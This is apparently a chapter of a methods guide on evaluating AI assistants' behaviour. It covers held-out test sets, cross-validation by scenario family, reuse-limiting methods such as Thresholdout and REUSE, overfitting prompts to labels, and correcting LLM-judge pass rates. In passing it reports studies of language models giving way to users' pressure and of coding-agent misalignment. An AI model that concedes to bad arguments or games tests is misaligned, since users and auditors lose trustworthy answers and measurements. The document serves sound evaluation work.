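Suppose an audit has only 12 families. Holding out four would give a test worth about 17 independent cells, with a standard error of nearly ten points, and would leave only eight families for development. *Cross-validation* by family makes better use of them:

1. Divide the 12 families into four groups of three.
2. Set one group aside, start from the original prompt and improve it using the other nine families.
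3. Run the finished prompt on the group that was set aside.
4. Repeat this for each of the other groups, again starting from the original prompt, and average the four results.

Every family serves as a test once, so the average covers 240 cells and its standard error is closer to six points. This standard error is approximate because the four prompts share most of their development families.

Researchers often keep related items in the same group when they train classifiers. *Do Encoders Suffice?* (2026) compares models that judge whether a reply is harmful, using replies from 16 language models to the same set of questions. It divides the replies into five groups and keeps all replies to a question in the same group, so that a judge can't learn about a question from one model's reply and then be tested on another model's reply to it. For its main results on questions about scientists, *When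 the Wrong Key Wins* (2026) likewise keeps all questions about one person together.

Cross-validation works less well when people write the prompts. An auditor who has read the transcripts of nine families can't forget them before the second round, and by the third round will have read every family. Different people could handle each round, or an automatic optimiser could start afresh each time, but few teams will want to write four prompts by hand. Cross-validation also measures the procedure for writing prompts, not the prompt that goes into use. If the auditors then write a prompt using all 12 families, that prompt will not itself have been tested. And if they use the cross-validated scores to choose between procedures, the winning score will be slightly too high because it was selected for being the highest.

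The margin of error is also hard to estimate from the test itself when there are few families. A common method, the *cluster bootstrap*, draws whole families at random with replacement, recalculates the pass rate and repeats this many times. Qiu found that its nominal 95% intervals contained the true score 85% of the time with ten mathematics templates, 53% with two code repositories and never with one. Widening ordinary intervals by a factor of the square root of a design effect estimated on other data raised this coverage to between 93% and 98%. In an audit, the development families can supply that estimate, but no calculation makes up for situations missing from the test. If time allows, writing another 20 families will usually help more than any statistical method.

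### Divisions in published protocols

METR's guidelines, described earlier, divide tasks into a development suite and a test suite. METR released the guidelines in version 0.1 of its evaluation resources and called the accompanying protocol a "beta" and an early working draft. The UK AI Security Institute's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* summarises a checklist for finding the most that a model can do, which includes establishing a baseline, running a pilot study, avoiding data leakage and dealing properly with differences between training and test data.

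Specific proportions appear in NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from an international network of government AI institutes that refers to the British protocol for details. It recommends three separate sets:

- two to five items for trying things out by hand;
- 70% to 80% of the items for tuning;
- 20% to 30% for the final evaluation, which evaluators should not look at while tuning.

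The phone contract division falls within these ranges if development and selection count together as tuning. NAAIMES calls the percentages a rule of thumb, because the absolute size of the sets usually matters more. The guidance mainly concerns capabilities and explicitly excludes evaluations of how a model tends to behave. An auditor of behaviour can use the same three sets, but should apply the percentages to families and check that the test set is large enough to give the required precision.

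AILuminate, a benchmark from the industry consortium MLCommons, tests how chatbots respond to hazardous requests in 12 categories. Version 1.0 has 12,000 practice prompts and 12,000 private prompts for official tests in each language. According to MLCommons' *Robust Assessment Standard*, several suppliers wrote more than twice as many prompts as the benchmark needed, and both sets came from these. MLCommons released a tenth of the practice prompts openly and provides the rest on request. Developers can use practice results internally, but *Technical Users* allows only official results to appear under MLCommons' name.

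This division gives developers prompts to work with and bases the published score on different ones. The same suppliers wrote prompts for both sets to one specification, so a good official score is evidence of how a system handles new prompts of the same kind, but much weaker evidence of how it handles prompts from other authors. MLCommons (2026) has since announced plans to include prompts by volunteers, public contributors and hired specialists, record who wrote each prompt, and check the balance of the 12 categories whenever it adds or removes prompts.

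Private prompts can also leak when the evaluator sends them to a developer's own servers. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) describes a trial at Google with MLCommons, the Singapore AI Safety Institute and two other partners. The trial tested a Gemini Flash Lite model on confidential benchmarks in a secure computing environment, where Google could not see the prompts and the evaluators could not see the model's weights. Without such an arrangement, auditors who can reach a model only through its developer's service have to rely on the developer's promise not to keep or use their test cells.

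## How often can a held-out set be used?

Under the strict rule, auditors can use a held-out test set once. Before they open it, they fix everything that could change the result:

- the target, including the exact model version, prompt and tools;
- the judge and its rubric;
- the analysis, including which pass rates they will report, how they will calculate the margins of error and what score counts as passing.

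They then run the cells and report the result, whatever it is.

*The Generic Holdout* (Nakkiran and Błasiok, 2018) compares this rule with *preregistration*, in which scientists commit to a hypothesis and a method before collecting any data. Preregistration gives a valid test but prevents scientists from exploring the data for ideas. Auditors with a held-out set can explore the development cells as much as they like and need to commit only before the final run. However, every further test needs a new set of cells.

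Using a held-out set "once" means learning from its results once, however many times the software runs. The auditors may run every cell five times, or report all four conditions separately, if they planned to beforehand. A run that crashes before anyone sees a result does not count as a use. But if someone looks at the first 100 verdicts and then adjusts the rubric, only unseen cells from other families can still give a clean result.

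### When the test fails

Suppose the auditors of the phone contract assistant require a pass rate of 80%, and their prompt passes 72% of the 300 test cells. They read the 84 failures and notice that the assistant often ignores the user's circumstances. They add a sentence about this to the prompt, rerun the same cells and get 86%.

The 72% is still a fair estimate for the old prompt, but the 86% is not a fair estimate for the new one, because the auditors used what they learned from these cells to write it. All 300 are now consulted cells and belong to the development set. That includes the 216 that passed, since the auditors compared them with the failures to decide what to fix.

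The rerun is still useful as a development result. It shows whether the new sentence in the prompt works on the cases that led to it, and whether it broke any that used to pass. A bad result is more believable than a good one because reuse tends to push scores up, so if the new prompt still fails the cases it was written to fix, the repair has not worked.

To say more than that about the new prompt, the auditors have three options:

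| Remedy | Main cost | What they can report |
|---|---|---|
| Keep a reserve batch from the start | Fewer cells in each test | A clean but imprecise pass rate for the new prompt |
| Write fresh cells after the repair | Time and new labels | A clean pass rate, on cells that may be easier or harder |
| Report the failed test beside the repair | No further testing, so no clean estimate | The old prompt's pass rate and what they changed |

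When there are few families, keeping batches in reserve makes each test less precise. Splitting the 15 test families into three batches of five leaves 100 cells in each. With the correlation assumed earlier, a batch gives about as much information as 21 independent cells, and its standard error at a pass rate of 80% is about 9 points. A test on one batch could reveal that a prompt passes only half of all cells, but it would often miss a drop from 80% to 70%. A compromise is to test on ten families, with a standard error of about 6 points, and keep five in reserve.

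Each batch also gives a bad prompt another chance to pass by luck, so the auditors have to apply the usual correction for repeated tests. To keep the prompt's total chance of passing at 5%, they have to limit its chance on each of the three batches to about 1.7%.

Reserving cells makes most sense for a team that expects to fail the first test. A team that thinks its prompt is nearly finished would do better to run all 15 families together, and write new families if the prompt fails. If there is no time for that, the auditors should report the 72%, describe the repair, and say that the 86% comes from the cells used to guide the repair. Readers shouldn't assume that the true rate lies between the two figures, because the new sentence may do harm in situations that neither run covered.

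### Limiting what the test reveals

Several methods let people reuse a held-out set by restricting what they learn from it. A program, or someone outside the team, keeps the set and gives only limited answers to questions about it.

*Thresholdout*, by Dwork and colleagues, can answer questions about many averages, such as the pass rates of successive prompts:

1. Choose a tolerance, such as 4 points, and a budget for the number of times the development and held-out sets may disagree.
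2. Calculate each new prompt's pass rate on both sets.
3. If the rates differ by less than the tolerance, after adding some random noise to it, return the development rate.
4. If they differ by more, return the held-out rate with random noise added, and deduct one from the budget.
5. Stop answering when the budget runs out.

Usually, the auditors learn only that the prompt does about as well on the held-out cells as on the development cells. The noise limits how much any answer can depend on a single cell, a property called *differential privacy*. When Dwork and colleagues' simulated analyst used Thresholdout on data with random labels, it no longer overfitted the held-out data. In a second simulation, 20 of the variables were related to the label, and the analyst still built a good classifier.

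The formal guarantee from Dwork and colleagues needs far more data than an audit has. Under their theorem, answering 20 questions to within 10 points with 95% confidence takes about 1.1 million independent cells, even if only one disagreement is allowed. They did not intend the values in the proof for direct use, and their simulations used looser settings with 10,000 held-out examples. An audit with 15 families is too small even for those settings.

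The *Ladder*, by Blum and Hardt, tracks only the best score so far. The organisers choose a step, such as 10 points. If a new prompt beats the best published score by more than the step, they publish its score, rounded to a multiple of the step. Otherwise they publish the old best score again, so the auditors don't learn the new prompt's score.

With a step of 10 points, the published score can improve only about ten times, however many prompts the auditors try. This limits the number of possible sequences of published scores, and the worst-case error grows only with the cube root of $\log(k)/n$ for $k$ prompts and $n$ cells. On real submissions to a Kaggle contest, the Ladder produced a leaderboard very close to Kaggle's own, though there had been little overfitting to prevent.

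For an audit, the Ladder's guarantee is again too weak. With 20 prompts, a step of 10 points and 300 independent cells, Blum and Hardt's proof gives a margin of about 47 points. Teams also have to share one ladder. According to *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015), the number of cells needed to guarantee a given accuracy grows in proportion to the number of accounts receiving feedback. Ten auditors who each test their own prompts could therefore need ten times as many cells.

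Nakkiran and Błasiok's method returns even less, only whether the candidate prompt passed. If the auditors agree to stop at the first pass, every answer before it is "fail", so they could in principle have written the same series of prompts without a test set, by assuming that each prompt had failed. The series is therefore effectively fixed in advance, and the ordinary correction for multiple tests works. Dwork and colleagues had already described a similar method, SparseValidate, which limits the number of failures instead.

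This is the most practical of the simple methods for an audit. If the auditors allow themselves one attempt, a prompt needs to score about 88% on the 300 test cells to show that its true pass rate is above 80%. If they allow 20 attempts, each test can have a false-alarm rate of only 0.25%, and the required score rises to about 94%.

Continuing to test after a pass requires a much lower false-alarm rate for each test. If an auditor runs at most $s$ tests, stops after $k$ passes and uses a false-alarm rate of $p$ for each test, the chance of any false pass is at most $s^k p$. Stopping after three passes in at most 20 tests would require a false-alarm rate of about six in a million. Nakkiran and Błasiok also suggest keeping a second small held-out set to measure the strength of the evidence for a confirmed hypothesis. An auditor could use one to estimate the pass rate of the prompt that passed.

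A team that learns only "fail" has to find the fault in its development cells, and the fault may not appear there.

### REUSE and the paired sign test

*Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* (Sun, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) extends the yes-or-no idea to a long series of improvements. Its method, REUSE, is designed for AI systems that repeatedly modify themselves or other systems, but it also applies when a person rewrites a prompt. In each round, the proposer suggests one or more candidates. REUSE compares them with the current version on a fixed evaluation set and returns only the *promotion decision*, which is whether a candidate replaces the current version and, if so, which one.

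For pass-or-fail results, REUSE uses a *paired sign test*. It ignores the cells where both versions pass or both fail, and looks only at the *flips*, where the outcomes differ. If the new prompt is no better than the old one, it should win each flip with a probability of at most one half. With $M$ flips, of which the new prompt wins $n_+$, the test calculates

$$\pi = P\left(\text{Bin}(M, \tfrac{1}{2}) \ge n_+\right)$$

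Here $\pi$ is the chance of at least $n_+$ heads in $M$ tosses of a fair coin. If the new prompt wins 16 of 20 flips, $\pi$ is about 0.6%.

REUSE promotes the candidate only if $\pi$ is small enough, and the limit depends on what has already happened. Let $\alpha$ be the permitted chance of any false promotion in the whole run, $K$ the number of candidates per round, $t$ the round and $p$ the number of earlier promotions. The error budget for one comparison is

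$$\delta_{t,p} = \frac{\alpha}{t(t+1)\,(p+1)(p+2)\,\binom{t-1}{p}K^{p+1}}$$

The factors $t(t+1)$ and $(p+1)(p+2)$ spread $\alpha$ over all possible rounds and numbers of promotions. The binomial coefficient counts the ways $p$ promotions could have been distributed among the earlier rounds, and the powers of $K$ account for which candidate won each promotion and which is now being tested. Together, these terms give a union bound over every history that could have led to this comparison. These histories form the same kind of tree that made total scores so hard to correct for, but the tree has far fewer branches when the proposer sees only decisions.

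Sun and colleagues spend half of each budget on the sign test and half on a lower limit for the size of the improvement. With $\alpha$ = 0.05 and one candidate per round, the requirements are:

| Round | Earlier promotions | Error budget | Share for the sign test | Wins needed in 20 flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.0125 | 0.00625 | 16 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.0042 | 0.0021 | 17 |
| 5 | 0 | 0.0008 | 0.0004 | 18 |
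| 5 | 1 | 0.00007 | 0.000035 | 19 |
| 20 | 1 | 0.000001 | 0.0000005 | Not possible |

A round counts only if it uses the evaluation set. If two prompts differ in 20% of 300 independent cells, REUSE can reliably detect improvements of about 8 points or more in round 1, and about 12 or more in round 5 after one promotion.

The cells of an audit come in families, so this test is too easy to pass. If a new sentence fixes one scenario in all 20 of its wordings, the new prompt wins 20 of 20 flips and $\pi$ is about one in a million, although the auditors have learned about just one situation. They could instead count the families in which the new prompt does better. With 15 test families and no ties, it would have to win 13 in round 1. If the auditors had already promoted one prompt, it would have to win all 15 in round 5, and no result in round 6 would be strong enough. Counting families also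 ignores the size of each change, so a prompt could pass in round 1 by doing slightly better in 13 families, even if it did much worse in the other two.

### What the REUSE experiment found

Sun and colleagues tested REUSE on a program that classifies forest cover from map data. In each of 200 rounds, a small language model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, proposed up to eight changes to the program's settings. They ran every method 30 times with different random seeds, using evaluation sets of 2,000 and 10,000 examples. To find out which promotions were real improvements, they used 50,000 further examples that none of the methods could access. The results with 2,000 evaluation examples included:

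| Method | Promotions | False promotions | Final improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Promote the candidate with the largest gain | 390 | 75 (19.2%) | 7.04 points |
| Elite (edit one of the four highest scorers) | 429 | 89 (20.7%) | 6.72 points |
| Correct for 1,600 possible tests | 38 | 0 | 2.35 points |
| REUSE | 97 | 0 | 7.02 points |

False promotions therefore fell from as much as 20.7% to 0% with REUSE. But simply promoting the change with the largest measured gain led to the same final performance, so that method's false promotions did little lasting harm. The evaluation set overstated its total gain by only 0.43 points. REUSE is more valuable when every accepted change has to be a real improvement than when only the end result matters.

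The comparison with the simple correction also overstates REUSE's advantage. REUSE first screened candidates on 20,000 development examples and sent few of them to the evaluation set (about four per run in a follow-up experiment), while the simple correction tested every candidate in every round. When Sun and colleagues made REUSE test a candidate in each round, it still made no false promotions, but it made only one promotion per run instead of about three. Much of its success seems to come from rarely using the evaluation set, which auditors can do without its mathematics.

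REUSE was tested on settings for a classifier, with thousands of independent examples. Nobody has shown that it works as well for prompts and a few hundred related cells.

### What happens to the guarantee when people read transcripts

REUSE's guarantee depends on two main assumptions. The evaluation cells must be an independent random sample that was not used to create the starting system or the development data, and the proposer may then learn about the cells only through promotion decisions. Auditors must also keep the judge and rubric fixed.

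Reading even one transcript breaks the rule about decisions, because the next prompt can then depend on details of that conversation, and the error budget covers only histories of promotions and rejections. Starting again with a new budget on the same cells doesn't help, because the starting prompt would already depend on those cells. Seeing a total score also breaks the rule, though it reveals much less. Sun and colleagues suggest that later versions could allow rounded scores if the budget accounted for the extra information.

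The assumption of independent cells fails even if nobody reads anything, unless the auditors sample and analyse whole families.

### Keeping a record of access

None of these rules can work unless the auditors know how people have used each cell. A useful record states who saw which cells, in what detail, and what changed afterwards. For the phone contract audit, with its test families in three batches, part of it might be:

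| Date | Who learned something | Cells | What they saw | What changed afterwards | Status of the cells |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 March | Both prompt writers | Development families | Transcripts | Prompts 2 to 9 | Development |
| 20 March | Both prompt writers | Test batch 1 | "Fail" | They decided to revise prompt 9 | Reusable, with a correction |
| 21 March | Both prompt writers | Test batch 1 | 31 failed transcripts | Prompt 10 | Development |
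| 2 April | Whole team | Test batch 2 | Total score | Nothing | Clean result for prompt 10 |

The level of detail matters because batch 1 was reusable on 20 March but not on 21 March. Sun and colleagues publish a similar list for their proposer. With REUSE, the proposer received the current settings, accuracy and error rates on the development data, and earlier promotion decisions, but no accuracy figures from the evaluation set.

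The auditors should also record the tests that led to no change, since the correction depends on how many tests they ran. The record should include AI agents that write prompts or grade responses, along with their saved notes, which another agent may read later. Ideally, software should log each time a file is opened, because people forget what they looked at. The auditors still have to record by hand what they learn in conversation, such as a colleague's description of a failure.

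### Generating replacement cells

Language models make fresh cells much less work to produce. With Bloom, the audit tool described at the beginning, auditors can generate hundreds of scenarios from one *seed*, which is a description of the behaviour and any examples they supply. If they finish the prompt before generating the cells, nobody can have read those cells while writing the prompt. People still have to check and label the scenarios.

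However, new cells from the same seed and generator are not independent of the old ones. A model that wrote a scenario about two phone contracts may well write another about two broadband contracts, with the same kind of user and mistake. A prompt repaired on the old scenario would then pass the new one even if it did not work on other kinds of scenario. The seed can also carry information over directly, if the auditors added a failed transcript to it as an example or reworded its description after reading failures. The new cells then partly repeat what the auditors already know.

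Generating more cells doesn't solve this. Suppose a prompt's pass rate has a standard deviation of 6 points across the seeds and generators used to produce the scenarios. An estimate of its average pass rate across them then has a standard error of at least 6 points if it uses only one generator and seed, even with a million cells. Using three independently chosen generators and seeds would lower that minimum to about 3.5 points.

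Auditors who need replacement cells should therefore write a new seed, preferably use a different model, and compare the new scenarios with every consulted family. As with any change of author, they should also run the old prompt on the new cells. They could instead generate one large pool at the start and draw each batch from it at random. The batches will be about equally difficult but will all share the patterns of one generator.

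### Failures too serious to leave unread

Suppose a family of tests concerns medicine doses, and the assistant accepts a dangerous dose after a user objects. Auditors should read that transcript and repair the fault, even if those tests can then no longer serve as held-out tests. Leaving the transcript unread to protect the test set is hard to defend when somebody could be injured.

One conversation is enough to show that the model can accept a dangerous dose under the old prompt, and reusing the test doesn't make that finding less reliable. But once the auditors have read the transcript, they no longer have a clean way to show that the repair works. A critic of Anthropic's Claude 4 assessment saw the same difficulty with saving some evaluations for the final model.

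They can limit the loss by having someone outside the team read the transcripts of the failure and give the prompt writers a short description, such as "accepts a higher dose when the user claims to be a nurse". The prompt writers then create new development scenarios about doses and use them to repair the prompt. A one-sentence description reveals much less about the test cells than the transcripts would, and it discourages a repair that fits only one conversation. The auditors should then test the new prompt on reserve families that include dose questions.

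It would be wrong to move the dose family to the development set and report the pass rate on the other 14 families as the test result. If the assistant passed 80% of all the test cells but only 20% of those about doses, the pass rate would rise to 84% only because the auditors had removed a family for failing. The report should keep the original 80% and describe the failure.

If the auditors have no reserve batch and the assistant is already in use, waiting for a new test could leave users at risk, because the repaired prompt is probably safer than the old one. The auditors can release the repaired prompt after checking it on the development cells, block questions about doses where possible, and write new dose families for a proper test as soon as they can.

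## What is tuning to labels?

*Tuning to labels* means making changes because they raise label agreement on known cells, whether or not they serve the criterion. The result is sometimes a prompt full of rules that each fit one cell, and sometimes a general rule that also matches the labels on new cells, even though the labels reward the wrong behaviour. The rules for reusing a held-out set keep label agreement reliable as a measurement, but they can't make the labels right.

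### How special-case rules accumulate

An auditor who reads a failed cell can nearly always fix it with a sentence about that cell. The auditor adds the sentence, reruns the cell, sees that the result now matches the label, and moves on to the next failure. Few people later delete such a sentence, because the old failure might return. In the phone contract audit, the prompt could slowly fill with rules like those in the second column:

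| Failed cell | Rule that fixes this cell | Rule that serves the criterion |
|---|---|---|
| The user's employer pays half of B | Halve the price if an employer pays half of a phone contract | Recalculate when the user adds a fact that affects the answer |
| The user sold contracts for ten years | Do not defer to people who have sold phone contracts | If a user cites only experience, keep the answer and ask for the reason |
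| The user says B has more customers | Ignore customer numbers when comparing phone contracts | Check whether the user's reason bears on the question |

Ten narrow rules, each fixing one of the 100 labelled cells, raise label agreement from 80% to 90%. If each of the ten situations comes up in one real conversation in 1,000, the rules improve at most 1% of conversations. They are also present in all the other conversations, where any of them could make a reply worse, which is one reason to review every flip.

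Rubrics grow in the same way. For example, the judge might fail a reply for saying "it's your call" when a person had passed it, so the auditor adds the phrase to a list of exceptions. The judge's verdict on that reply now matches the person's, but the same phrase may be a real concession in another reply.

### Evidence from automatic prompt optimisers

In *TextReg*, Fu, Yu and colleagues (2026) studied this problem in software that improves prompts automatically. A language model criticises the failures on a few training examples, then rewrites the prompt to fix them. In an object-counting task, the new prompt might include a broad rule, such as listing every item before counting, or a narrow one, such as counting tomatoes as vegetables.

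Fu and colleagues define a rule's *scope* as its average relevance to the inputs that the prompt should handle, on a scale from 0 to 1. They then define the inefficiency of a prompt $p$ with $|p|$ tokens and a mean scope of $\bar{s}$ as

$$I(p) = |p|\,(1-\bar{s})$$

A prompt of 300 tokens with a mean scope of 0.2 has an inefficiency of 240, and a prompt of 100 tokens with a mean scope of 0.8 has one of 20. Nobody can measure scope directly, so their method, TextReg, never calculates this number. It relies on a language model's judgement instead:

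1. Sort each proposed correction into general rules, patches for single cases and matters of style, and keep only the general rules.
2. Record how often later failures lead to the same rule, and treat repetition as evidence that the rule is general.
3. After each rewrite, check whether the prompt has grown by more than 20% or become narrower. If so, ask for shorter or more general wording in the next rewrite.
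4. Keep any correction that the task needs, even if it makes the prompt longer.

Fu and colleagues compared TextReg with two existing optimisers, TextGrad and REVOLVE, on logic puzzles. In one kind, the model has to work out where an object ends up after a series of swaps. The optimisers worked only with puzzles about three objects. The table averages two kinds of puzzle, and its last column also averages four small models:

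| Optimiser | Length of final prompt | Correct on new three-object puzzles | Correct on five- and seven-object puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|
| TextGrad | 351 tokens | 91% | 53% |
| REVOLVE | 131 tokens | 89% | 55% |
| TextReg | 160 tokens | 89% | 60% |

Anyone who chose a method by its score on the held-out three-object puzzles would have picked TextGrad. But its prompts did worst on the larger puzzles, where on average they did no better than a plain instruction to think step by step. The three-object test puzzles didn't reveal this weakness because they were too similar to the training puzzles, even though none had leaked into training.

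TextReg's lead partly comes from extra computation, because it calls the language model about twice as often as TextGrad. When Fu and colleagues let TextGrad choose among eight rewrites at each step, which used slightly more calls than TextReg, the average gap on the larger puzzles shrank from 7.0 points to 2.3. The experiment also doesn't prove that narrow rules caused the failures, because only a language model judged which rules were narrow. Prompt length alone doesn't explain the failures well, because REVOLVE's prompts were the shortest and still did worse than TextReg's.

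An auditor can do the easiest part of this method by hand. They record proposed rules in a notebook and add a rule to the prompt only when it would address failures in two or three different scenario families. An urgent safety fix would be an exception.

### Rules that carry over and are still wrong

A general rule can also repeat the labellers' mistakes. Suppose the people who labelled the phone contract audit found weak arguments persuasive and marked those cells "change". An auditor who studies the labels might then write the rule "change your answer whenever the user gives a reason". This rule is short and broad, and it matches every label in the development set.

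An assistant tuned to the development set's labels will also match the labels in the held-out test set if the same people wrote both. It could match the labels in all 300 test cells while giving in to bad arguments in the 75 weak-argument cells. Its true pass rate would then be 75%, but it would keep scoring 100% on fresh cells from the same labellers.

Adaptive overfitting is a different fault, and the two call for different checks:

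| | Adaptive overfitting | Tuning to faulty labels |
|---|---|---|
| On new cells with the same labelling fault | The gain disappears | The gain remains |
| On new cells whose labels follow the criterion | The gain disappears | The gain disappears |
| What reveals it | Unused cells | An independent check of the labels |

If a tired labeller occasionally clicks the wrong button, only a special-case rule can match the mistake, and a held-out set will show that the rule is useless. But if the labeller consistently misunderstands the criterion, the errors follow a pattern, so one general rule can fit them wherever they occur.

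In both cases there is a point beyond which more agreement means worse behaviour. If 10% of labels are wrong, an assistant that always behaves correctly will agree with only 90% of them. To reach 100%, it would have to misbehave in exactly the cells with wrong labels. When there are two possible labels, an assistant that agrees with 90% of these labels could have a true pass rate anywhere from 80% to 100%. Tuning pushes the true rate towards the lower end, because the remaining disagreements increasingly come from the wrong labels.

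### When people disagree about the right label

Some labels are open to dispute but aren't mistakes. *Beyond Social Pressure* (Au and Noronha, 2026) tested whether language models keep a position when a user attacks it with philosophical arguments, such as the claim that nobody can know anything. GPT-4o, as judge, compared each reply with the one the model gave without pressure. It scored the reply 0 if the model held its position, 1 if the model partly gave way and 2 if it gave way completely.

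Two people graded the same 30 replies. On the simpler question of whether the model had given way at all, they agreed on 70% of the replies, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.395. The judge's kappa with people on the same replies was between 0.405 and 0.469. Au and Noronha conclude that the errors come mainly from ambiguity near the boundary between labels, and that the judge has no systematic fault.

The figures suggest that the judge agreed with a person about as well as the two people agreed with each other. But with only 30 replies, the 95% interval for the human kappa runs from roughly 0.1 to 0.7, so the comparison could easily have missed a large difference. It also can't establish that the judge is accurate, because when people agree poorly, a judge can match them by being just as inconsistent or by making some of the same mistakes.

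Their explanation fits the wider check on 152 replies, where 97.4% of the judge's scores were within one step of the human score. Most disputes were therefore about where a partial concession begins. That boundary has a large effect on the results. Nemotron 3 Super gave way least often of the eight model configurations when partial concessions counted (23.3%), but it had the second-highest rate of complete concessions (10.0%). A developer choosing a model has to decide which of these rates matters, and can't use agreement statistics to do so.

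Disagreement between labellers also limits how far it makes sense to tune. If two labellers agree on 70% of cells and a prompt matches the first labeller on 95%, it must match the second on between 65% and 75%. Tuning for the last few points of agreement with one labeller mostly reproduces that person's view. It is better to ask whoever is responsible for the criterion to decide the disputed cases, write the decision down, and relabel the affected cells. If they can't decide, the auditors can leave those cells out of the main pass rate and report them separately.

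### Criteria that change during grading

People often discover what they want only by grading outputs. They need criteria to grade, but seeing the outputs leads them to revise those criteria. Shreya Shankar and colleagues described this problem in 2024 and called it *criteria drift*.

In the phone contract audit, a labeller might begin by passing replies such as "A is cheaper, but it's your choice". After 60 replies, the labeller notices that some users would take this as permission to ignore the calculation, and starts failing such replies. Both views are reasonable, but the first 60 verdicts now follow a different criterion from the rest. A judge can match all the verdicts only if its rubric includes exceptions that make no sense, and an auditor who doesn't know about the change may well add them.

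The remedy is to store the current wording of the criterion with every label. When the wording changes, somebody should regrade the earlier cells it affects. A useful check is to mix 20 early cells into the last batch, without their old labels, and see whether the labeller gives the same answers.

A change of criterion can also be a way to excuse failures. If the new wording mainly turns the current prompt's failures into passes, someone who hasn't seen the prompt's results should decide whether to adopt it. If a held-out transcript inspired the new wording, that transcript's cell now counts as consulted, even though nobody changed the assistant.

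### Fitting and testing a judge

A judge needs its own data split, made up of graded responses. Hamel Husain and Shreya Shankar, who teach a course on evaluating AI products, recommend reserving 10–20% of these as possible examples for the judge's prompt, 40–45% for development and 40–45% for the test. The example set can be small because a language model needs only a few examples to follow a rubric. As with the assistant's own cells, all responses from one scenario family should stay in the same set.

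Auditors revise the judge's rubric using the development responses. Once the rubric is final, they run the judge on the test responses to measure the share of good responses it passes and the share of bad ones it fails. These are the true positive and true negative rates, known in medicine as *sensitivity* ($q_1$) and *specificity* ($q_0$).

A random test sample often contains too few bad responses to measure specificity. If 80% of 90 responses are good, only 18 are bad, and a measured specificity of 70% has a standard error of about 11 points.

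Zhang and Coston (2026), in *When Do LLMs Model the Right Target?*, asked language models to write code for statistical predictions and used a judge to check, among other things, whether each model had described its own code accurately. An author graded 105 responses by hand. These were selected before any judge outputs for them were available, so nobody could have favoured responses that the judge handled well. Judge and author agreed on 102 of the 105 (97%), but kappa was 0 because the judge had passed every response, including the three with inaccurate descriptions.

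Three bad responses are too few to show that the judge is unreliable. A judge that catches 60% of faults would miss three in a row about 6% of the time. Zhang and Coston chose another sample of 45 responses for unusual methods and difficult cases. Agreement on the same measure was 43 of 45 and kappa was 0.646, so the judge recognised some faults. They kept the judge after looking at the individual disagreements as well as the statistics. Adding difficult responses is sensible when failures are rare, but the auditors should calculate sensitivity and specificity separately, because overall agreement depends on how many hard cases they added.

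### Correcting the judged pass rate

Once auditors know a judge's error rates, they can reverse the earlier formula for the pass rate that a judge reports. If the judge passes a share $p$ of responses, the correction in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* gives the true pass rate $\theta$:

$$\theta = \frac{p + q_0 - 1}{q_0 + q_1 - 1}$$

The earlier judge had a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.70, so a judged pass rate of 60% is corrected to 0.30/0.60, or 50%. But if the auditors measure these rates on the development responses, which guided the rubric, they might find a sensitivity of 0.95 and a specificity of 0.90. The formula then gives 0.50/0.85, or about 59%. Correcting with these inflated rates removes only about one point of the judge's ten-point overstatement.

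The denominator shows when the method breaks down. If sensitivity and specificity add up to 1, the judge passes good and bad responses equally often, and its verdicts contain no information about $\theta$. The closer the sum is to 1, the more the formula magnifies chance errors. With $n$ judged cells, and with $m_1$ good and $m_0$ bad responses in the judge's test set, the standard error is approximately

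$$\frac{1}{q_0+q_1-1}\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n} + (1-\theta)^2\,\frac{q_0(1-q_0)}{m_0} + \theta^2\,\frac{q_1(1-q_1)}{m_1}}$$

If the example above used 300 independent cells and a judge tested on 45 good and 45 bad responses, the corrected pass rate would have a standard error of 8.3 points, so the 95% interval for the true pass rate would run from about 34% to 66%. The uncorrected 60% looks far more precise, with a standard error of only 2.8 points, but it is ten points off. Judging more cells would help little, because uncertainty about the judge's error rates would still leave a standard error of 6.8 points. Narrowing the interval substantially would take more human grading. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* suggests grading a small pilot sample first, then putting the remaining effort into whichever kind of response, good or bad, contributes more to the uncertainty.

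The correction works even if the assistant now produces more good responses than when the auditors tested the judge, as long as the judge's error rates on good responses and on bad responses stay the same. A new prompt can change those error rates, so the auditors should also have people grade some of the responses produced with it.

The formula also defines a good response as one that human labellers pass. If the labellers share a misunderstanding of the criterion, the corrected figure accurately estimates how often they would approve, but it measures the criterion no better than their labels do.

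### Rechecking only the disagreements

When a judge and a person disagree about a response, rechecking it sometimes shows that the judge was right and the person missed something, so the label should be corrected. But auditors create a problem when they recheck only the disagreements and then measure the judge against the revised labels.

Suppose a judge agrees with 80 of 100 labels. The auditors recheck the 20 disputed cells and change 12 labels to match the judge, so agreement rises to 92%. Suppose also that all of these decisions are correct, but that the judge and the original labeller were both wrong in eight of the cells where they agreed:

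| | Cells | Judge correct | Original label correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| They agree and are right | 72 | 72 | 72 |
| They agree and are wrong | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| They disagree and the judge is right | 12 | 12 | 0 |
| They disagree and the label is right | 8 | 0 | 8 |
| Total | 100 | 84 | 80 |

The judge's true accuracy is 84%, eight percentage points below the new agreement rate. The recheck improved the labels, which are now 92% correct, but it did not cover the errors that the judge and the labeller shared.

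Rechecking only the disputed cells can't lower agreement, whatever the recheck finds, because each cell either stays disputed or becomes an agreement. An auditor who decided each of the 20 disputed cells by coin toss would raise agreement to 90% on average. If the auditors then calculate sensitivity and specificity from the revised labels, those figures are inflated too, and the inflation carries into the correction formula.

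Medical researchers know this procedure as *discrepant analysis*. Some evaluations of new tests for infections such as chlamydia used a third test only on samples where the new and established tests disagreed. Statisticians objected in the 1990s that this made the new test look more accurate than it was, because samples that both tests got wrong never received the third test.

Transluce's *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* describes how researchers refined a rubric using a partly one-sided check. They ran the judge on 100 random sessions and rewrote the rubric after spot-checking cases it had flagged as severe. Later they had a second model, GPT-5.6 Sol, argue against each severe verdict, reviewed the disagreements and changed the rubric again. This procedure suits their main concern, which was to avoid false alarms about severe misbehaviour. It is much less likely to find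 severe cases that the judge missed, although the researchers also compared the results with a small set of hand-made labels.

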